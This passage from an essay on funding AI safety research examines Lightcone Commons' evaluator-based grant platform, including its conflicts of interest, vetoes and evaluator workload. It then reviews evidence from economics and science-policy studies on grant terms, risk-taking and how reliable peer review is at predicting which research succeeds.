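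Splitting the bill addresses a problem that Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes. Each donor would prefer others to fund a popular project first, to save money for causes that only that donor cares about. But a participant can still pretend not to want a project and leave the others to pay for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people could game the system in some ways, but says it would be obvious if they did. He writes about AI for a living and is one of the platform's evaluators.

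Habryka also kept a form of speculation grant, in which a funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the budget. The grantor can therefore take a risk on one project and still have money for the next if other judges agree that the first deserved funding.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave another $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund about $2 million each, and two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them. Any of them could withdraw before the end. Applications closed on 23 August, and by mid-November the platform had announced that participants had decided the first round's grants.

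Even the top of that range is only about 2.5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Moskovitz's participation means that the fortune behind Coefficient Giving would also pay for a second set of opinions, which could help a project that Coefficient Giving's staff had overlooked or rejected.

### Evaluators who know the applicants

In a small field, the people best able to judge a project often know the applicants, and some run organisations that need money themselves. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes choosing about five evaluators for an earlier programme partly because their networks included applicants and referees. Knowing an applicant can help an evaluator see past a badly written proposal, but can also make them too generous.

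Two of the six Main Track evaluators in SFF's 2025 round had a clear conflict of interest, because Malo Bourgon was MIRI's chief executive and Nate Soares was its president. The Main Track recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million, which is consistent with both staying out of the decision but doesn't prove that they did. Their track also recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, and MIRI was to receive half of that programme's total grant on its behalf. It is harder to say whether this kind of link should disqualify an evaluator.

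Lightcone Commons has similar overlaps. Its first evaluators include Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the chief strategy officer of Epoch AI. Habryka selects the evaluators, except those whom funders bring, and is one himself. He does not restrict which organisations they may recommend, so he has not ruled out their own. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, which gives them a reason to do careful work but also to tell funders what they want to hear.

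Defenders can reply that being friends with a decision-maker helps an applicant more at a foundation where one person decides. On Lightcone Commons, a biased evaluator directs only the money that funders choose to entrust to them, and funders can read nearly all the evaluations before committing anything. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can also rule out good ideas. The blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications to its grants programme in 2025, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) mentions complicated conflicts of interest as one reason for turning down applicants with great ideas.

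This defence is weaker if the evaluators all have the same friends. Soares and Mowshowitz evaluated grants for SFF in 2025 and then joined Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh, another Lightcone Commons evaluator, also runs the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which both put money into the first round. Habryka has worked on grants for both of those funds and for SFF. A new applicant can therefore meet many of the same people at several apparently separate funders. These people may also share assumptions about AI, so their opinions may not be independent.

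A simple improvement would be to let evaluators comment on organisations they work for but not set the amounts those organisations receive. Funders could also bring in evaluators from outside this circle, which Lightcone Commons allows.

### When one backer is enough

A system that lets one enthusiast fund a strange but valuable idea will also let one mistaken person fund a harmful one. Suppose twelve evaluators consider a project that would speed up dangerous AI work, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it is excellent. If they make their mistakes independently, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of them will want to fund it. The chance that a majority will make the same mistake is less than one in a million.

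The problem also appears in the example with two evaluators. If A thought Z would do serious harm and assigned -10 to each sum Z might receive, taking turns would still give Z $300,000, because A could not change B's choices. Under averaging, all three of Z's average values would be negative, and the money would go to X and Y.

80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about adverse selection, because the proposals still looking for money include many that other funders turned down for good reasons. With enough separate judges, a bad project may eventually find one who misses its flaws. Judges can reduce this risk by sharing notes, and Lightcone Commons plans to show evaluators past comments on applicants if the people who wrote them have made them visible.

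A veto would be a stronger safeguard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had one in its early days, according to its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. Lightcone Commons deliberately gives nobody the power to block another person's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to cooperate on the projects they agree about, and a veto would let any one of them stop work the others valued. It would do the most harm to strange ideas, because they are likely to have at least one determined opponent. Donors could also usually get round a veto by making the grant outside the platform.

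These are good reasons not to veto research that merely seems pointless, but they are much less convincing for a project that could help someone build a weapon or speed up an AI race. A funder could still let one enthusiastic backer approve most grants and ask a second person to check only for serious harm. Lightcone Commons already lets funders require a review before their chosen grantors make immediate grants.

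### Nine minutes an application

Asking many people to judge the same applications takes a lot of time. Mowshowitz has evaluated applications for SFF four times. In 2026 he and his colleagues considered more than 200, even after SFF had removed those without an initial endorsement. SFF expects each evaluator to spend 30 hours on a round, which is about nine minutes per application if none of that time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. SFF also required him to look at every application more than once, which he found fairly unproductive. He supports the S-process overall but thought this part was breaking down.

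Lightcone Commons tries to fix this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. Its staff first read every application and rate it from one to five stars, and evaluators can use AI tools. Habryka still expects a new evaluator to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round. That comes to 120 to 170 hours over a first year with four rounds.

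Many of the people he wants to recruit are busy with other important work. They include Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind. Losing three or four weeks of their time would be a real loss to research, but if a foundation hired either man as a full-time grant officer, he would have to stop doing research altogether.

If evaluators specialise, only one or two of them may read a typical application, and the applicant then gets little benefit from the other eight. The early star ratings may also influence what busy evaluators read, and that would give the platform's staff some of the central power the process is supposed to spread. One reader raised this concern when Habryka announced the platform.

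Funders have to spend time too, and Habryka suggests about 10 hours for those deciding which evaluators to trust and about 50 for those choosing projects themselves. A donor with a demanding job may prefer the 10 hours, but would then judge the evaluators mainly by how well they write and argue.

### Who answers for a grant

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to know who was responsible for it. SFF's 2025 recommendation of $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute combined $958,000 from the Main Track, $584,000 from the Freedom Track and $93,000 from the simulated evaluator. If the grant fails, each evaluator can say they supported only part of it. Three of the twelve evaluators were anonymous, so the public could not hold them to account.

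Applicants may also learn little about why they were rejected. The head of CAIP complained about vague rejection letters from single funders, and a larger group will not necessarily explain its decisions better. Lightcone Commons encourages its evaluators to explain their rankings but does not require it. Funders and evaluators also choose whether to publish their grants and rankings, according to its *Apply for funding*.

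Inside the platform, though, evaluators leave a better record than a committee that only announces its verdict. By default, every funder and evaluator can see how each evaluator ranked the projects, and evaluators who use a pseudonym must keep it from one round to the next. In a few years, a funder could check who supported a project early and who ignored it, and use that to decide whom to trust.

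Regranting makes responsibility clearer still, because each grant has one or more named people behind it. Manifund publishes all of its regrants, increases the budgets of people who choose well, and lets newcomers prove themselves with small sums. Becker was one of its first regrantors and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A funder can learn at little cost that a regrantor with $50,000 has poor judgement, and give the next budget to someone else.

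## Do looser terms lead to better research?

Manifund gives bigger budgets to regrantors whose early choices go well. Funders often treat researchers the same way, renewing a grant only if the first results are good. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso showed how this rule can discourage the most valuable work. He modelled an employer who wants a worker to try something new but can see only whether each attempt succeeds. The worker can use a known method, try an untested one or shirk.

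### A good plan that looks bad at first

Suppose a research team works for two periods. Its known method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 45 percent chance of success at first, but a success would suggest that it works well and raise its chance of succeeding again to 80 percent. A failure would lower that chance to about 16 percent, so the team would then do better to return to the known method.

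If the team uses the known method twice, it can expect 1.0 successes. If it tries the new method first, it can expect 0.45 successes in the first period. In the second, it has a 45 percent chance of using a method that works 80 percent of the time, which contributes 0.36 expected successes, and a 55 percent chance of returning to the known method, which works half the time and contributes 0.275. The expected total over both periods is 1.085 successes. The team accepts a slightly worse first period in exchange for information it can use in the second.

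In this example, the new method would be worth trying even if its initial chance of success were only 39 percent. The information is more valuable if the team has longer to use it. Over three periods, the new method yields at least 1.72 expected successes, compared with 1.5 for the known one. Manso also points out that experiments are worth more when colleagues can copy a discovery, as other laboratories often can when research is published.

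The table shows what changes if the funder stops paying after an early failure.

| | Known method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes if funding lasts for both periods | 1.0 | 1.085 |
| Expected successes if funding stops after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Chance of renewal if funding stops after an early failure | 50% | 45% |

The new method still produces more expected successes, so a team that cared only about its research would choose it. But renewal also pays the team's salaries, and the new method makes renewal less likely. A team that valued renewal, apart from the research it funds, at more than 1.2 successes would choose the known method. People who would otherwise lose their jobs could easily value it that much.

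Manso's solution is to pay nothing extra for early success and to reward later success. An early success is a poor sign that the team tried something new, because the known method succeeds early more often. Two successes in a row are a better sign, since they happen 36 percent of the time with the new method and 25 percent with the known one. The later reward also gives the team a reason to work hard from the start. If a new method is very likely to fail at first, the employer may even do best to pay for an early failure.

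The employer has to commit to these terms in advance, because after a failure it may be tempted to end the contract. In Manso's model, a series of short contracts works as well as a long one if the employer only wants the known method repeated. A long contract works better for encouraging a new method, and sometimes no series of short contracts will work.

Manso calls the effect of threatening to stop paying ambiguous, because the threat discourages shirking as well as experiments. If the new method takes much more effort than the known one, the threat makes people less willing to try it. If they find the new method easy or enjoyable, the threat may help because it mainly stops them from shirking. The model therefore does not show that funders should never make such a threat.

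Manso's ideal contract therefore differs from both of the invented team's contracts. The project contract is too strict early on, because the team loses money if it misses its first milestone. The core contract pays the same whatever the team achieves, so it offers no later reward unless the team expects its work to affect the next grant.

### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) tested these ideas on 379 participants in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district but said he had never tried another location.

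The best location was by the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade. The manager's lemonade was expensive, sour and green. A participant who moved to the school had to make large changes to at least two other things to earn as much as before, so exploring was likely to reduce earnings at first.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. The table shows how often participants tried a location outside the business district in the first ten periods, and how many were at the school in the last period.

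| Pay scheme | Participants | Early periods spent outside the business district | At the school at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends halfway if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends halfway | 78 | 59% | 65% |

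Participants did best when early failure did not reduce their pay and later success increased it. Under these terms they also earned the highest average profits, 111 francs (the game's currency) per period, compared with 102 under a fixed wage and 96 when every period counted towards their pay.

The fixed wage is the closest of these schemes to core support without conditions. It left people free to explore, but they put in less effort than people under the best scheme. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds, and 55 percent kept careful records, compared with 82 percent. The fixed wage still seemed to work better than paying for every period's profits, though the gap between 60 and 40 percent was only weakly significant.

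The threat of ending the game early undid most of the benefit of forgiving failure. Promising 250 francs ($2.50) to people whose game ended early seemed to restore part of it. However, the final-period figures (45 percent at the school under the plain threat and 65 percent with the promised payment) leave out people whose game ended halfway, who were 18 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second. When Ederer and Manso looked at everyone's choices halfway through, the threat still reduced the number at the school, but the payment had no statistically clear effect.

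The result also depends on what people had to do to keep playing. Ederer and Manso set the profit target low enough to reach without exploring, so anyone worried about missing it could safely follow the old manager's advice. A funder that renewed grants only for teams that had tried something new would create the opposite incentive.

Because Ederer and Manso assigned the pay schemes at random, their experiment is strong evidence that forgiving early failure can cause people to explore more. It is weaker evidence on whether research funders should want this, because the game always had a better location to find and measured success exactly. A session lasted about an hour and paid an average of $24, whereas a researcher might spend years looking for a better method that doesn't exist.

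The pay scheme could also have been a hint, since someone who earns nothing for the first ten periods may guess that the designers want them to explore. In another version, 70 people saw both the exploration scheme and the scheme that paid for every period, then rolled a die to decide which they got. Of the 38 who got the exploration scheme, 69 percent still ended up at the school.

*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat all five schemes with at least 379 people in China and the first three with at least 144 in the United States. In March 2026 the registry still listed the study as ongoing, with no results.

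Studies of companies suggest the same. Ederer and Manso cite studies that found that firms that gave their heads of research longer-term incentives produced patents that were cited more often, and that start-ups whose investors tolerated failure were more innovative. These studies cover real research, but firms that are already innovative may choose different pay schemes and attract more patient investors.

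### Scientists with Howard Hughes money

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for the same effect among working scientists by comparing two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, gives most of its grants for defined projects. A typical grant lasts three years, and the money stops if the NIH does not renew it.

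The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large nonprofit, chooses "people, not projects". It usually appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction whenever they liked. They received detailed advice from eminent colleagues, and anyone who lost an appointment had two more years of funding while they looked for money elsewhere.

In practice, these terms were close to Manso's ideal contract. About 15 percent of the scientists lost their appointment at the first review, and 28 percent of the rest lost it at the second. Those who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first. The institute also asked for only five papers from the previous five years, though a typical scientist had published 25, so scientists had little to gain from producing many minor ones.

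The study followed 73 Hughes scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and his co-authors had no data on the runners-up, so they compared these scientists with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young researchers in the same fields. The prizes were small, and the winners still had to raise money elsewhere, mainly from the NIH. They left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

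Azoulay and colleagues estimated, using their preferred method, that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent. It raised the number among the most cited 5 percent of papers in the life sciences by 55 percent, and the number among the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The last figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 23 to 215 percent, and estimates from the study's other methods range from 44 to 162 percent. All the methods showed an increase, but a funder should not expect looser terms to double the number of breakthroughs.

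The Hughes scientists also seem to have explored more. Their papers covered newer topics and overlapped less with their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited them.

Hughes scientists also produced 31 to 41 percent more "flops", depending on the method. A flop is a paper with a lower citation ranking than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see this as evidence that the institute encouraged risk-taking, because selecting brilliant people should not by itself lead to more failures.

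But Hughes scientists published more papers of every kind, so more flops would be likely even if they took no extra risks. Their total papers rose by about 26 percent and their flops by 31 to 37 percent under the two methods that weight the groups to make them comparable, so the share of their papers that flopped rose only slightly. The number of failed projects may have risen more, since a project that fails completely may never produce a paper.

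For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate. The Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that compared the groups at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit from the extra freedom.

### What the Hughes comparison cannot separate

The institute chose its scientists carefully, and this may explain some of their success. Before their appointments, they had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for past success, but they could not adjust for promise that only the judges saw. Universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply, but the judges may still have recognised people who were about to try something new.

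Prestige is a less likely explanation. If other scientists had cited Hughes investigators just because of their title, citations to the investigators' older papers should have risen after the appointment. Azoulay and two other colleagues checked this and found only a very modest effect.

Money is harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference. The institute's research budgets were generous, and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study in which extra NIH money had little effect on citations, which suggests that money alone did not produce the difference, but they warn that this finding may not apply to such exceptional scientists. The main results also do not show how many breakthroughs each dollar buys, which a funder with a fixed budget would want to know.

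Hughes laboratories may also have attracted better junior staff. The 73 Hughes scientists trained 83 people who later won one of the early-career prizes, almost as many as the 90 trained by the far larger comparison group. If talented students prefer laboratories with secure money, looser terms help a laboratory partly by drawing those students away from other laboratories.

Even if the institute's terms caused the whole improvement, the study cannot show which of them mattered. The appointments were longer than NIH grants, gave researchers more freedom and more room to fail, and came with better advice. A funder that copied only the freedom might therefore see a much smaller improvement.

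Azoulay and colleagues tell a story suggesting that forgiveness may matter more than freedom from a fixed plan. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH funded him anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked within four years, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the research that followed.

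The terms of a project grant did not stop Capecchi from changing his plan. By his own account, the decision was dangerous because his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time. Few people tell stories about scientists who ignored their reviewers and failed, so his case cannot show how often such decisions succeed. But it suggests that removing an earmark changes little if researchers still need quick results to win their next grant.

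### How much length and size matter on their own

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated a grant's size from its length, two features that the Hughes appointments combined. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American research institutions and offered each an imaginary grant that could pay for any research. They randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. The professors then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

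Overall, 61 percent said they would expand projects they already had, 53 percent would take on riskier projects and 33 percent would move into less familiar work. Professors who received longer grants were more likely to say they would take on riskier projects, but only if they had tenure, a post that a university can rarely take away. Longer grants also made professors less interested in speed, whether or not they had tenure.

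Professors with larger grants were more likely than those with smaller ones to expand what they were already doing, and less likely to explore. This is a reason to doubt that more money alone will lead a team to look for new directions, though expansion is what Coefficient Giving wants from its latest grant to Redwood.

All these effects were small. Making grants 15 to 30 percent longer or larger would shift the share of professors choosing a given change to their plans by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The Howard Hughes institute later extended its appointments from five years to seven, saying that stable support lets researchers take more risks. By Myers and Tham's estimates, the two extra years would change the plans of only a few scientists in a hundred.

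The professors did not seem to want longer grants very much either. On average, they would give up about $50,000 of a grant to make it last one more year. They valued a 1 percent increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as a 1 percent increase in its length.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the professors whom Myers and Tham emailed completed it, although respondents had similar grants and publications to non-respondents. The grants in the survey were hypothetical, and a professor who said that a long grant would encourage risk might act differently after receiving one. The professors' real grants paid about 16 percent of their salaries on average, so most of them did not depend on the next grant for their living.

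The findings of the survey and the Hughes study can both be right. Myers and Tham varied only the length and size of grants, all of which let researchers choose their research. The Hughes effect could have come from forgiving reviews, good advice or skilful selection, none of which Myers and Tham tested. They conclude that the design of grants probably affects who applies more than it changes what those people do. If so, a funder that offers looser terms may attract more adventurous applicants without changing how they work.

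### Competition and steady money in Japan

Universities can provide a form of core support by giving their own researchers money without a competition. Japan has long had both this block funding and competitive project grants, and since 2004 the government has shifted its support towards the competitive grants. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh used survey data from a large sample of Japanese researchers to compare the novelty of papers produced under each type of funding.

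On average, competitively funded papers were more novel than block-funded ones, which suggests that looser money does not always encourage new ideas. But this advantage did not extend to junior researchers and others with low standing in their profession. In an earlier presentation of the research, Walsh, Lee and Wang suggested that new ideas fare worse in competitions when these researchers propose them.

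The study does not show that competition makes scientists more creative. Researchers may save their most original ideas for competitions and use block funding for routine work, or reviewers may pick the more original projects. Either way, competition would sort ideas without improving them. The study is still a useful warning to advocates of core support, because steady money can also pay for years of ordinary work.

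The Japanese result also complicates the lesson of the Hughes study. The institute gave freedom to people who had already proved themselves, but in Japan researchers with less standing seemed to lose out when they had to compete. They may need secure money the most, but a funder judging by track record has the least reason to give it to them.

A funder could offer both kinds of money. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* compares several systems in a theoretical model and argues that giving everyone some basic funding and awarding the rest by peer review often works better than combining peer review with a lottery. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the Japanese finding that neither kind suits everyone.

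### How far this applies to AI safety

None of these studies looked at AI safety, but they measured what people did or planned to do, while the surveys of charities that received unrestricted gifts measured how healthy people thought their organisations were. In AI safety, the closest match to a Hughes scientist is an experienced researcher with a strong record, such as Geoffrey Irving at Resolution. The evidence for giving such a person freedom is fairly good, but it is weaker for giving the same freedom to his organisation, because Resolution is hiring a new team, while Hughes scientists already ran laboratories at established universities.

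Most people in AI safety have much shorter records. The Howard Hughes institute could avoid taking risks on beginners because other funders had already tried them out. It preferred candidates with NIH grants, which it took as a sign that they could manage a laboratory, and it looked for a major paper written without their former supervisors. An AI safety funder that supported only proven people would need somebody else to fund their early work. Small project grants and regrants can fund that work, though the Japanese results suggest that judges may overlook some of the most original beginners.

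The largest difference between the professors in Myers and Tham's survey and AI safety researchers at nonprofits is tenure. Longer grants encouraged only tenured professors to take more risks, and hardly anybody at a nonprofit has tenure. Longer grants might still encourage risk-taking at nonprofits, because a grant there often pays the researcher's whole salary, so a longer one also makes the job more secure. This might provide some of the security that tenured professors already had. A professor without tenure doesn't gain that security, because they have to impress a committee by a fixed date, which a longer grant does not move. This explanation is a guess, and a similar survey of AI safety researchers would be a cheap way to check it.

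Researchers who could easily find well-paid work at an AI company have less to fear from losing a grant than an academic biologist does, so the threat of non-renewal may not make them as cautious as Manso's model predicts. But other staff, such as policy researchers and managers, may have fewer alternatives, and even an engineer with several job offers may care a great deal about keeping a particular team together.

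Many people also accept lower pay to work on AI safety because they care about the results, so shirking is less of a worry. Among people on a fixed wage in the lemonade experiment, 65 percent of those who worked hard ended up at the school, compared with 47 percent of those who did not. The groups were small, so the difference could be chance, but it suggests that motivated people may do well without a later reward. A funder should worry more about a team working hard on the wrong problem than about shirking.

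The later reward is also the hardest part of Manso's contract to copy. An experimenter can measure success in francs, and the Howard Hughes institute could ask eminent biologists to judge five papers. If an AI safety funder cannot tell after five years whether a team has succeeded, it cannot reliably reward later success, even if it forgives early failure. Its grant then works like the fixed wage, which did worse than Manso's scheme in the laboratory but probably better than rewarding every early result.

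Advice is also scarce in AI safety. The Hughes scientists met every year to discuss their work and defended it before a panel of leading researchers at each review. AI safety's few grantmakers could hardly find time for a detailed discussion with every grantee. A funder could pay researchers from other teams to review a grantee's work halfway through a grant and promise that their comments would not affect the funding. The grantee would then get the feedback that Manso considers essential to exploration without being judged on early results.

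A funder could also test looser terms directly by randomly assigning half its chosen grantees to project grants and half to core support of the same size and length, then comparing how many teams in each group took up new lines of work. The Alignment Project's first round had 60 grants. With 30 teams in each group, a funder could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 40 to 76 percent in the share of teams that changed direction. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent, it would need nearly 400 teams in each group, so several funders would have to run the same test for years.

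## Can funders tell in advance which research will succeed?

The Howard Hughes institute chose its scientists carefully before it gave them freedom, and nobody knows how much of their success came from that choice. Other ways of funding research also depend on a funder's ability to choose. Written criteria help only if the proposals that score well go on to do well, and a funder that commits $160 million to one laboratory must be able to recognise a good one. Most of the evidence on whether funders can predict success comes from medical research, where they have kept review scores for decades.

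### What a good score predicts

At the NIH, a committee of scientists scores each application. The agency turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. Two researchers at Harvard and Boston University compared these percentiles with the results of 137,215 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that credited each grant within five years, the citations to those papers, and related patents.

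Reviewers might have given good scores to famous scientists, who would have done well anyway. So the two researchers compared grants that the same committee had considered in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, experience and university. The table shows how results changed when a grant's score was about 10 points worse.

| Result | Change with a score about 10 points worse |
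|---|---|
| Papers | 7% fewer |
| Citations | 15% fewer |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | 16% fewer |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 19% fewer |
| Papers among the most cited 0.1% | 22% fewer |
| Patents | 14% fewer |

The difference in citations was about 20 percent before the adjustment for applicants' records, and most of it remained afterwards. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have found in a list of past papers.

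The scores predicted the most successful papers better than they predicted ordinary ones, which is encouraging for a funder that wants a few large successes. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 percent than grants with scores near 10, and that difference is about as large as the average number of such papers per grant. The scores did not help funders avoid weak papers, since grants with good and bad scores produced about equally many papers in the bottom fifth by citations.

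Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They noted that many of the grants had scores too poor to be funded today, and kept only the 102,740 with a percentile of 20 or better. Among these, the score accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. In a random pair of one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out from those with worse scores.

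Both analyses can be right. Fang and colleagues removed the quarter of grants with the worst scores, so they were testing whether scores could rank proposals that reviewers already thought were good, which is harder. Reviewers may be able to separate weak proposals from strong ones, and spot a few exceptional ones, without being able to rank the rest.

The two analyses also measured different things. Even among the better grants, where the median was 128 citations, a score 10 points worse was associated with about 96 fewer citations on average. But citations varied by hundreds between grants for reasons unrelated to the score, so the score was a poor guide to how any single grant would do. The NIH makes thousands of grants and can benefit from a small average advantage, but a funder that makes twenty a year would hardly notice it.

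Fang and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining link between scores and citations came from timing, because newer grants tended to have better scores and newer papers tend to collect more citations. Timing can't explain the earlier result, which compared grants from the same year.

Neither analysis included applications that the NIH never funded, so the data would not show whether reviewers had rejected an idea that would have started a new field. About 1 percent of the grants had scores worse than 50, and the NIH usually funded these because staff made an exception. They did better than their scores predicted, which hints that reviewers do sometimes reject such ideas. The group is small and staff chose it carefully, but the result supports letting grant officers overrule a score, as ARPA-E's programme directors can.

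### How far reviewers agree

A reviewer's score is a poor guide if another reviewer would have scored the same application very differently. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested how far reviewers agree by copying the NIH's process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. The NIH had funded all of these applications, some immediately and others only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*.

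Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement among grant reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was -0.05, slightly worse than chance. Each panel had reached a consensus, but different panels reached different ones on the same applications. So an AI safety fund whose managers all agree after a meeting should not take this as evidence that they are right. The managers could at least write down their scores before they talk, so that the fund can later check whether the scores from before or after the discussion better predicted which research succeeded.

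Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a larger experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, while a typical NIH application has about three. This let them estimate reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. With three reviewers, the reliability of the overall score was only 0.2, and raising it to 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures fit the formula *k*/(*k* + 12) for the reliability of an average from *k* reviewers. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 36.

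Reviewers agreed most about the investigator and least about the project's significance, where about 20 reviewers would have been needed to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers agreed more about investigators because anyone can count a scientist's papers and grants. If so, reviewers may agree because they use the same shortcut, even if it is a bad way to find good research. A funder that relies on track records will make more consistent decisions, but not necessarily better ones.

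These experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are, because the NIH eventually funded every project in them, and reviewers agree more easily when some applications are terrible. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, including rejected ones. Average reliability was moderate, ranging from 0.50 to 0.65. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for this European Union fellowship and training programme agreed closely even before they met.

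*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* seems to support the idea that reviewers are better at rejecting applications than at choosing them. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the best. Chance may explain some of this gap. If two reviewers each approved a random fifth of applications, the second would agree with 80 percent of the first one's rejections and only 20 percent of the approvals. The reviewers in the study agreed more often than that on the best applications, but not by a wide margin.

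Better criteria would probably help only a little. The head of CAIP wanted AI safety funders to score applications on written rubrics, but the reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' experiment already used the NIH's official rubric and still disagreed. In Norway, only about 3 percent of the disagreement between reviewers came from some being consistently harsher or more erratic than others. Most of it depended on the particular application or on unexplained differences between judgements. Hesselberg and colleagues think that clearer criteria and more structured forms would bring only incremental gains. Applicants could still use a rubric to learn what a funder wants, and not knowing this was a large part of the complaint.

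If AI safety evaluators agreed only as well as the scientists who reviewed the 48 NIH proposals, the average score from four ARM Fund managers would have a reliability of 0.25. The reliability would be 0.5 for SFF's twelve evaluators and 0.14 for two people reading an application to Lightcone Commons. Actual agreement could be higher, since open calls in AI safety attract newcomers and probably a wider range of quality. It could also be lower, because NIH reviewers share standards developed over decades, while AI safety researchers still argue about what the main problem is.

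A process like SFF's is meant to let one person's enthusiasm count, so disagreement is not necessarily a fault. A lone supporter may have seen something the others missed, or may have been in a generous mood when scoring. SFF could find out which is more common by checking whether projects with one enthusiastic backer later did better than projects with broad, mild support.

### Experts and unfamiliar ideas

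Adding judges reduces the effect of random disagreement but not of a bias they all share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues looked for two such biases in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school wanted new ideas for research on a hormone-related disease and received 150 short proposals. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 scientists, who scored them out of 10 without knowing who had written them.

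In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest from it. The researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so the difference is good evidence that closeness caused the lower scores. They think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. If only the closest experts had judged each proposal, its ranking would have shifted by more than 30 places on average.

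This could distort decisions on a platform where reviewers choose which proposals to read. If specialists in AI control review one proposal and generalists review another, the first may lose because its reviewers know more about the subject. A funder could reduce the problem by comparing each specialist's scores only with that person's other scores in the same area.

The researchers also measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of the standard keywords for its subject and methods had never appeared together in a published paper. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

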